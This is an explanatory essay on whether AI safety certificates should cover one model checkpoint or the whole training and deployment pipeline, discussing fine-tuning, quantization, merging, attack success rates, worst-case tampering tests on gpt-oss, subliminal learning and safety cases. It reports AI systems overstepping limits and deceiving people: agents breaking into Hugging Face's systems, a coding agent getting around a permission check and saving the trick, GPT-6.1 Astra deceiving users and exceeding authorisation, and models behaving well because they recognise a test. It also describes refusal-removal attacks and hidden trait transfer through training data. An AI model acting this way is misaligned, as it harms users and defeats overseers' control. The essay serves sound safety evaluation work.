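# Whether AI safety can be certified for a single model checkpoint or only for the whole training and deployment pipeline

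## Checkpoints, pipelines and what a safety certificate covers

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts these weights. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it refuses requests for things like bomb-making instructions or the text of a scam. Each test runs on one set of weights, but people often use the model with different weights. A company may train the model further on its own documents, or a hobbyist may compress it to fit on a laptop or blend it with another model. Each of these steps can change the model's behavior, including the behavior the developer tested, so people who work on AI safety disagree about what a safety claim should apply to.

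A *checkpoint* is one saved set of a model's weights. Strictly speaking, changing any of the weights creates a different checkpoint. The *pipeline* is the sequence of training, modification and deployment steps that a model goes through, together with the safeguards around it, such as filters that screen questions and answers. A *derivative* is a model made from another model. A *safety certificate* is a claim, backed by evidence or proof, that a stated object meets a stated safety requirement under stated conditions. The term covers both mathematical proofs and developers' published test results, and it doesn't imply official approval.

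### One model, from pretraining to release

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished ones. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model flow" for everything that went into building the family, which is roughly the training half of a pipeline.

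The smaller version has seven billion weights. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Training on another 100 billion tokens improves its mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further 50 billion teach it to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is a poor assistant.

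Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts at this stage come from three safety datasets. Next, preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and shifts the weights towards the better one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The team ran this stage on a mixture of general chat, mathematics and code. It chose the final checkpoint by average benchmark score, answer length and an informal hands-on trial.

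Olmo's training path branches and draws on other models. The team started instruction tuning for the chat model from the weights of a sibling it had trained to reason at length. Many of the answers treated as better in preference training came from Alibaba's Qwen3. For the larger Olmo, the team ran one stage twice in parallel and merged the results. Modifications that people associate with later users therefore also happen during the developer's own training.

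Most developers publish safety results for the release checkpoint alone, but here the saved stages allow a comparison. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested each stage on harmful prompts from two benchmarks, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. A Claude model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's own judge also scored the SORRY-Bench answers. The last column below gives the developer's own safety score, where higher is better.

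| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe % (Claude judge) | SORRY-Bench, harmful requests fulfilled % (own judge) | AILuminate, unsafe % (Claude judge) | Developer's safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 55.4 | 35.4 | – |
| After instruction tuning | 3.0 | 14.2 | 4.8 | 89.5 |
| After preference training | 5.3 | 24.9 | 8.9 | 89.9 |
| After reinforcement learning (released) | 3.9 | 24.1 | 9.8 | 87.6 |

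Post-training as a whole made the model far safer than the base, which is clear in every column. The final stage had mixed results. It helped slightly on SORRY-Bench, hurt slightly on AILuminate, and also hurt on the developer's score. The differences on the two benchmarks are about six prompts out of 436 and eleven out of 1,200, respectively, with one answer per prompt, so they are weak evidence. Each figure applies only to the checkpoint in its row, so the 3.0% for the instruction-tuned checkpoint does not describe the model that people download.

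### The descendants

Suppose a bank downloads the released checkpoint and trains it on its customer-service records. This further training on a smaller dataset is called *fine-tuning*, and it replaces the weights θ with θ + Δ, where Δ is the change from the new data. Often the bank would leave the original file unchanged and use a popular method called LoRA, which stores Δ in a small separate file, an adapter. The bank then loads the adapter alongside the original weights or merges it into them. No figure in the table describes the fine-tuned model. The bank's records contain nothing harmful, but Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

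The bank next wants a cheaper copy of the model. *Quantization* stores each weight at lower precision, here 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. In a simple scheme, the tool picks a scale s for a small group of weights, divides each weight w by s, and rounds to one of sixteen levels. The model then runs on s · round(w/s) in place of w. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. This requires no training or data, but it changes nearly every weight slightly. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) points out that common export tools choose scales and break ties by different rules, so one model can end up as several 4-bit copies with different stored weights.

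People who compress models tend to check quality first. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that in ten of 45 compressed versions, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models without training on new data. The simplest method is a weighted average, (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ between 0 and 1, which works only for models of the same architecture. A hobbyist might average the bank's model with the original base to recover some lost ability. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when two other models were averaged with their bases in this way, scores on a toxicity test fell as the share of base weights grew, until they settled near the base model's level. The paper argues that such a merge can never be less safe than the base.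 That may well hold in practice, but averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour, so the arithmetic does not guarantee it.

*Distillation* trains a second model, the student, on the outputs of a first, the teacher. The teacher's weights don't change, and the student need not share any of them or even have the same architecture, so comparing the two models' files would not reveal that one was trained on the other's outputs.

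*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models. The ones it examined include versions for coding, for cybersecurity, and some whose makers set out to remove refusals. To keep track of such families, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose evaluating single states, the updates between them, whole sequences of updates and lines of descent as separate objects. They also distinguish descendants that someone tested and found unaffected from those that nobody tested. In the example, the bank's model, its 4-bit copy and the merge all count as untested until someone runs the tests again.

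### What attack success rate measures

Much of the evidence on these questions comes as an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. This rate depends on who or what decides which responses count as answers. For example, a model asked for fake news might write an obvious joke about a car that runs on pizza. A program that searches for refusal phrases would find none and count the response as a successful attack, though a human reader may see no harm in it.

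Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much such choices affect results. They gave the same 1,040 responses, from two Llama models under one attack, to eight automatic evaluators. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference between the models (4.2% against 5.0%). The older model looked more vulnerable under one classifier (4.4% against 1.9%, though this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests) and less vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation tool (3.5% against 7.7%). The moderation tool flagged 34 responses from the newer model that the human did not count as successful attacks. Nearly all of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

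All eight evaluators did agree that a second attack, which disables the model's internal signal for refusal, worked better than the first, by 58 points or more. Differences of a few points deserve much less trust, and even larger ones sometimes reverse when the judge changes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. A before-and-after comparison of a checkpoint and its derivative therefore needs the same prompts, settings and judge for both, which is how Gong and colleagues define the measured effect of an update.

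### Behaviour, durability and system risk

"Is this model safe?" can be a question about any of three quantities. *Behaviour* is how these weights act on a test distribution. In a slightly simplified form of the definition that Latif and colleagues use, it is

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[h(x, y)]$$

To measure a model's unsafe rate, an evaluator draws requests x from a distribution D, has the model with weights θ produce an answer y to each, and averages the scores from a judge h, which returns 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if not. The rate is a property of the weights only once D, h and the running conditions are fixed. When Latif and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of a small Qwen3 model without changing its weights, its unsafe rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. Rewording the requests can have a larger effect. Another small model fulfilled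 13.1% of the harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective of twenty alternative styles.

*Durability* concerns what the weights can become. Let m be a modification, c(m) its cost and B a budget:

$$W_B(\theta) = \max_{m:\; c(m) \le B} R(m(\theta))$$

This is the worst unsafe rate that anyone can reach within a budget of B, so a low value means a durable model. One can also measure how much modification the safe behaviour withstands by finding the smallest budget that pushes the unsafe rate past some tolerated level. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) holds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a claim of durability has to state the budget. The unit also matters, because researchers count training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and thousands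 of steps may sound like a lot but take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

*System risk* is the harm to expect from the weights in a given setting with given safeguards. A crude version is

$$H = N \cdot R \cdot (1 - f) \cdot L$$

where N is the number of harmful requests that arrive, R the unsafe rate on them, f the share of unsafe answers that the safeguards stop, and L the average damage from one that gets through. Take 1,000 harmful requests a day and an unsafe rate of 4%. Behind a filter that stops 90% of unsafe answers, four get out. If someone downloads the same weights and runs them without the filter, which Casper and colleagues call trivial to disable, forty do. If that person also fine-tunes the model until it answers 60% of such requests, the number is 600. The formula ignores a good deal, such as a model that acts through software tools instead of just answering, but it is enough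 to show that H can vary a hundredfold while the developer's certificate stays word for word the same.

Once the permitted modifications, the share of the budget each one uses and the test are fixed, the weights alone determine W_B. It is therefore a property of the checkpoint, even though it concerns later modifications, just as a beam has a breaking load even when nothing rests on it. An ordinary behavioural test measures only the value at a budget of zero. To learn more, an evaluator has to modify copies of the model and test those. Few developers report doing so. Among ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, Casper and colleagues found such tests for one, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

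Some of the dispute over certification is therefore about which property people mean. A checkpoint that refused 97% of harmful requests may lose those refusals after an afternoon of training. Someone who calls it safe and someone who calls it unsafe can both be right, because the first means R and the second means W_B. Clearer labels would not end the dispute, because it is also about evidence. W_B is a maximum over more modifications than anyone can try. Each attack an evaluator tries shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, so testing can refute a claim of durability much more easily than it can establish one.

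There are four main views about what a certificate should cover. The *fixed-checkpoint* view is that it should cover one exact set of weights and lapse when they change. The *pipeline* view is that it should cover the whole sequence of training, modification and deployment, including safeguards. Some defenders of this view say that safety is not a property of models at all. The *permitted-changes* view is that a certificate should cover a checkpoint and a stated range of modifications, with a new assessment required for anything outside that range. The *durable-checkpoint* view is that developers should build weights that stay safe under any later modification, so that one certificate can cover every derivative.

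## The case for certifying a fixed checkpoint

If a certificate applies to a fixed checkpoint, everyone can agree on what it covers. A model's weights are a file, and a standard program can compute a short fingerprint of that file, called a hash, which will almost certainly be different if even one digit changes. A hospital that downloads a model can compare hashes to check within minutes whether it has the weights that the evaluators tested. A pipeline is harder to specify because it includes people, filters and suppliers that change from week to week.

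Fixed weights also let other people repeat a test. If a developer reports that its model answers 4% of harmful requests, a university lab can load the same file, rerun the test and check whether it gets about the same figure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the benefits of open weights. Outsiders can look for gaps between a developer's claims and a model's behaviour, and they can attack the model with the same public tools that a criminal would use. Comparing a model before and after a change also requires fixed weights, so the other three views rely on measurements of single checkpoints too.

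### Hazards that lie in the weights

Some of what makes a model dangerous is in the checkpoint itself. As Casper and colleagues explain, models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers have found it hard to remove afterwards. One way to deal with dangerous knowledge is therefore to delete the relevant text before pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a model whose makers filtered out text about biological hazards. That model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing material through fine-tuning as models that relied on later safety training. Fortune (2025), covering similar research, reported that models trained on filtered data did just as well on most other tasks.

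Suppose a company runs a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same website, with the same users and safeguards. The knowledge about pathogens stored in their weights would still differ.

Knowing how a developer trained a model is also a poor substitute for testing it. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, it roughly halved several biology datasets. It then compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Someone who had read only the training description might have expected a safer model.

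Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) makes a general case for looking at the model. It responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which holds that safety depends mostly on context, except for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to make the model itself safer, and sometimes to change the system around it or the way people deploy it. O'Keefe adds that choosing well takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either option don't help.

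This is an argument about where to act, so it needs another step before it supports a certificate. If a developer changes the weights to reduce a risk, someone has to test the weights to see whether the change worked. That seems right, but it justifies certifying a checkpoint only for the hazards the developer addresses by changing the weights. If the developer relies on an output filter instead, testing the weights doesn't show whether the filter works. Even a model's lack of dangerous knowledge is only a partial protection. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook passage.

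### A release that nobody can undo

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. They put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at over three million a month. There is no reliable way to recall those copies, and a corrected version would help only the people who chose to install it.

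Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The developer's last real decision is therefore whether to publish a particular set of weights, which are all it controls. After release, other people determine how many harmful requests arrive, how good the filters are and how much damage an answer does. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should be more cautious when setting the capability levels that trigger concern for open models, because there may be no safeguards around the model to compensate for a mistake.

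The argument is much weaker for closed models, which a developer can withdraw or patch. It also doesn't show that an ordinary safety test is enough. A developer deciding whether to publish a file wants to know what will happen afterwards, including what other people will turn the file into.

### A safety card for one checkpoint

A certificate for a single checkpoint might look like the standard "safety card" that Chae, Kim and colleagues propose in their position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Developers would publish the card alongside a model's open weights. They would list which other models influenced it, what safety training it received, and how it responded when testers made harmful requests directly, through role play or over several turns. They would also list what nobody tested.

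Under the card's final notice, its safety claims apply "only to this specific release and checkpoint". Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card. Merging, distillation and further alignment training require a new safety evaluation. The makers of a derivative may refer to the original card but may not copy it word for word. If the bank in the earlier example published its customer-service model, it would need its own card.

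Chae and colleagues describe the card as disclosure, not a guarantee of safe use. They strongly recommend recording how the model behaved but leave benchmark scores optional, so a completed card might contain few numbers that anyone could check. The most useful entry for certification is the minimum effort testers needed to get past the model's safeguards, which is a rough measure of durability.

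Much of the card also concerns the pipeline. Chae and colleagues argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which systems shaped its training. A defender of the fixed-checkpoint view can accept this and still hold that the certificate is about the present weights. An evaluator can use a model's history to learn about those weights, as a doctor uses a patient's history to learn about the patient's present health.

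### Modifying the model before release

A developer can strengthen the certificate by modifying copies of its own model as a malicious user might and testing them before release. The certificate still applies to the original checkpoint, but it includes evidence about the worst case, W_B, as well as about the model's behaviour at release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why the worst case matters even if it is rare: many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but a few highly motivated ones could do serious harm.

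Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI gave the same tests to the larger model and to copies it had modified as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

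The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the level it calls "High", which for biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse. It also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run a further set of biology tests.

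| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
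| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The value of the extra work is clearest in the test of long written answers, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After modification, it outperformed the human experts, who scored about 20%. A developer that tested only the original checkpoint would have recorded perfect behaviour and learned nothing about what the model could do. More generally, the team reduced refusals to nearly zero without much loss of ability.

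In cybersecurity, the modifications made little difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for other reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that even the modified models did not reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

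The comparison with other open models was slightly uneven because the team fine-tuned only its own. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it probably was, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the release added little. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in comparing a release with existing models. Each release in a long series could be only slightly more capable than the last, and together they could still reach a dangerous level.

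The team ran its tests on a near-final checkpoint and reports that the released version has similar capabilities, which is plausible. But on a strict reading of the fixed-checkpoint view, the results apply only to the checkpoint that was tested, not to the file that people downloaded. Anyone who accepts them as evidence about the release is assuming that some changes to a model are too small to matter.

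METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining concern was the internal thresholds for High biological capability, which OpenAI said it had set in advance but did not disclose. A safety certificate, as defined earlier, needs a stated requirement. Outsiders can read OpenAI's general description of High, but they can't check which scores would have stopped the release.

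### What a lapsing certificate leaves uncovered

If most people use modified copies, a certificate that lapses at the first modification may cover very little of what is in use. A bank that fine-tuned the model before deploying it, for example, would no longer have a valid certificate when it served its first customer. It is hard to know how many people modify their copies, because developers can't track open weights after release, and download counts don't show whether someone changed the model before running it.

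Defenders of checkpoint certification can reply that the certificate should lapse when the model is modified. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals, so a certificate that passed automatically to every derivative would be false for some of them, and nobody would know which. The bank is better off knowing that its model is untested than relying on a certificate that may be false.

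They can also point out that a test may be valuable even if few people run the exact file. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, an unresolved flaw in one base can cause failures across all of them. A developer that finds the flaw before release can prevent those failures. A test that finds nothing is less useful, since a derivative can acquire problems that its base never had.

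The view then depends on the makers of derivatives to test their own models, and current practice is not encouraging. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2026. All but two had some kind of model card, and 376 included safety-related content. That count is probably too high, because it relied on a keyword list broad enough to include "environment" and "availability". Many of the safety sections only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without describing any test. A model's download count had almost no relation to how thorough its documentation was.

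Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting websites could verify cards, give well-documented models more prominence and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. They also propose cryptographic signatures and machine-readable records, which could help keep a card attached to a model as people pass it on. These measures might make it obvious when a certificate had lapsed, but they would not pay for the new tests. The fixed-checkpoint view can therefore be right that the bank's model has no certificate while doing little for the bank's customers.

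### Modifications that nobody tried

Even thorough pre-release testing leaves most modifications untried. Fine-tuning attacks alone can vary in their data, their length and the size of each weight update, and Casper and colleagues note that trying every combination would cost too much. Most research has concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by merging models, compressing them or removing some of their weights. A defence that works against one method may fail against another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

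One remedy is to test more widely and in a standard way. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tools for this and uses them to run nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. Defences also need outside testing. The paper notes that researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but when other teams attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred.

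Defenders can also limit the claim to attackers with a specified level of skill and budget. The certificate would then report that a capable team with those resources failed to produce a dangerous model. This isn't proof, but it can be good evidence if the team was strong. OpenAI used its own best training methods on gpt-oss, and few attackers could match them. But OpenAI had an interest in finding nothing, and Wallace and colleagues say they might have fallen short because their training data was limited, their software tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the material OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

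Specifying a budget also assumes that one attacker pays for everything. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the result for others to build on, a case OpenAI's threat model did not cover. A later attacker could start from the start-up's weights without paying for that retraining. The original checkpoint would be unchanged, but making a dangerous model from it would cost less. Cheaper computing and better training methods also lower this cost, so evidence about the worst case can go out of date even when the weights stay the same.

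The gpt-oss result has a further limit that better testing would not remove. The model's refusals had almost disappeared, so it passed because it lacked dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues, even small open models may reach the High level, and they call for new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Without such methods, a developer that finds its modified model dangerous can refuse to certify the checkpoint and keep the weights private, but the fixed-checkpoint view gives it no way to release them safely.

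## The case for assessing the whole pipeline

A developer can keep a dangerous model's weights private and still let people use the model by running it on its own servers, filtering the questions and answers, and closing the accounts of people who abuse it. Whether this is safe depends on the filters and the staff as well as the weights, so a certificate for the weights alone would not cover much of what determines safety.

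People who want to assess the whole pipeline make three separate arguments, often without distinguishing them. The argument from context is that the harm a model does depends on how people use it. The argument from change is that the system people use differs from the one evaluators tested. The argument from origin is that a model's history can reveal problems that tests miss. Someone can accept any one and reject the others, and each is a reason to assess a different part of the pipeline.

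### Harm that depends on use

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the text of the email may be ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails.

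This is a problem for the definition of the unsafe rate given earlier, in which a judge h scored each request x and answer y as harmful or harmless. The same x and y can be harmless in a marketing campaign and harmful in a fraud. The judge needs a third input, the context c:

$$R(\theta, C) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c) \sim C,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[h(x, y, c)]$$

Here C is the mix of requests and circumstances in a particular deployment. The model receives x but not c, so if an honest request and a dishonest one read the same, training cannot teach the model to tell them apart.

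Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about propaganda. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could therefore still help a propagandist, who would add the misleading framing afterwards. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. An email scanner, for example, can check where a link leads.

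McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, reach a similar position from traditional safety engineering. They call work on a general model's abilities and safeguards "upstream" safety, and the assessment of a product in its setting "downstream" safety. Their example is a humanoid robot, which needs a different safety assessment in a care home than in a factory. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

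Car makers can assess a part as a "safety element out of context", before they know where it will go. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a manufacturer could fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the back axle and each front wheel. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. Certifying a checkpoint means assessing a language model out of context in the same way, and a language model has far more uses than a motor.

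Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and models that cheat at their tasks. Recent events also favour Cullen O'Keefe's view that some safety measures belong in the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents, models that act through software tools, broke into Hugging Face's systems. The tendency to attack came from the models, since no criminal had tricked them with an innocent-looking request, but the attack could reach others only because there was a gap in the models' containment.

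The argument from context also gives no reason to assess training. An evaluator who accepted it would study the bank's filters, customers and staff, but could ignore how the developer made the model.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

The bank's fine-tuned, compressed model is an obvious case of the argument from change. A less obvious one is a system that changes while its weights stay the same. Gong and colleagues describe the state of such a system as

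$$S = (B, A, \theta)$$

where B is the computing environment it runs in, A is everything it has stored for later use, such as memories, skills and tools, and θ is the weights. They give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves the trick as a reusable skill. The agent can then use the trick in later jobs that have nothing to do with the first. A hash of its weights would be the same before and after, so by the test of identity that makes checkpoint certificates attractive, nothing has changed.

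Small changes can also add up. Suppose an evaluator approves any update that raises the unsafe rate by no more than one percentage point over the previous version. Ten updates could then raise it by ten points without failing any check. Comparing each version with the original would catch this, but the evaluator would have to keep the original and its test results.

Defenders of the fixed-checkpoint view can answer that evaluators should retest after every change. This works for the bank's fine-tuned weights. For the coding agent, evaluators would have to freeze the weights, stored skills and computing environment and test them together. This combined system is larger than a checkpoint but still a snapshot, and evaluators can test it without knowing how it was produced. The argument from change therefore supports testing more of the system, and more often, but it doesn't by itself justify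 examining the training.

Testing can miss failures even when the system hasn't changed, because real use lasts longer and involves more turns than a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures during internal use that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

### What a model can inherit

The best experimental support for the argument from origin comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in a set format. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it for its favourite animal in fifty different wordings. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning,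 though its training data never mentioned owls.

The team then tested a more worrying trait, with a teacher that was a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. Earlier research had found that such fine-tuning can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The team filtered the numbers again and also removed ones with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time. The original GPT-4.1 gave none, and students of normal teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

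The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, or at least starting from closely matched weights. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A short calculation suggests why. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's extra training move it a small distance Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to small changes in the weights around θ₀. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is then

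$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or doesn't move at all, whatever the input is about, even if it is only lists of numbers. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and learns from sampled text, so the proof helps explain the experimental results but could not have predicted how large the effects would be.

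Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave. In their experiments, though, testing the student's behaviour did reveal the trait, since the team found its love of owls by asking about it. Inspecting the data failed, because the team's language-model classifiers could not find the trait in the numbers. Knowing a model's origins helps most when evaluators wouldn't otherwise think to ask the right question, or when the model behaves well because it recognises a test, a possibility that Cloud and colleagues raise.

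The warning applies mainly to models that share a base. Many of the preferred answers in Olmo 3's training came from Qwen3, which has a different base, so a hidden trait would probably not have passed between them, although anything stated openly in the answers could have. The risk is greater when a company uses one of its own models to write training data for another from the same base. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users about its actions and went beyond what they had authorised. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that the company hopes to train later models from the same base. Evaluators of those models would want to know whether any of them had learned from text that GPT-6.1 Astra wrote.

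Gong and colleagues warn that a fault shared by several descendants of a model doesn't prove they inherited it, since they may have picked it up separately from a common source. To find out how they acquired it, an investigator needs to trace the training data and test the descendants independently.

### From a training record to an argument

A complete list of datasets and training stages would not explain why the resulting model should be safe. In *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that developers provide this explanation in a "training story", which has two parts. The training goal describes the model they hope to get, including how it should work inside and why a model like that would be safe. The training rationale explains why their training process should produce that model and not another one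 that performs just as well in training.

Hubinger illustrates this with a program that recognises pictures of cats. The developer might hope the model uses roughly the same visual cues as people. Good scores on the training pictures don't show that it does, because a model could reach the same scores in other ways. The rationale therefore has to include another reason to expect human-like cues, such as evidence that this kind of network learns simple visual patterns most easily.

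The same approach works for refusals. A developer might hope that its model refuses harmful requests because it recognises what they are asking for, when the model has only learned to react to certain phrases. Either kind of model would pass a test that used those phrases. The small model described earlier, which fulfilled far more harmful requests when they were written in a different style, looks more like the second kind. To write a training story, its developer would have had to explain why training should produce the first kind.

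A plausible training story is easy to write, but researchers often can't confirm that training reached the stated goal, because they have limited means of checking how a large model works inside. A story is most useful when it leads to a test that could prove it wrong, such as the rewording test.

A *safety case* is a broader kind of argument that sets out, with evidence, why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems also use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to make such a case that a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

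McDermid and colleagues describe how to build safety cases from a few basic arguments. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, that control measures would prevent it, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was an argument from inability, which rests on the checkpoint and modified copies of it. An argument from control has to include the filters and monitoring around the model. Training history matters most for an argument from trustworthiness, because a model that only appeared trustworthy might do as well in tests as one that was.

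Some safety engineers object to how AI researchers have used safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise most safety cases for advanced AI for starting only after training ends. The developer tests the finished model, finds nothing wrong and declares it safe to deploy. They say no other safety-critical industry would accept this. Airliners are safe because engineers worked to reduce the chance of harm throughout their design, with testing as one step among many. An AI developer working this way might change its pretraining because of a concern about biological weapons, and would keep updating the safety case until it retired the model.

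Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal to write a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect what happens at others. They found a published example that based its claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on test results, without explaining why the results supported the claim. Safety engineers call documents that merely confirm what a company had already decided "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their record in other industries, but can't rely on that record unless they also use those industries' methods.

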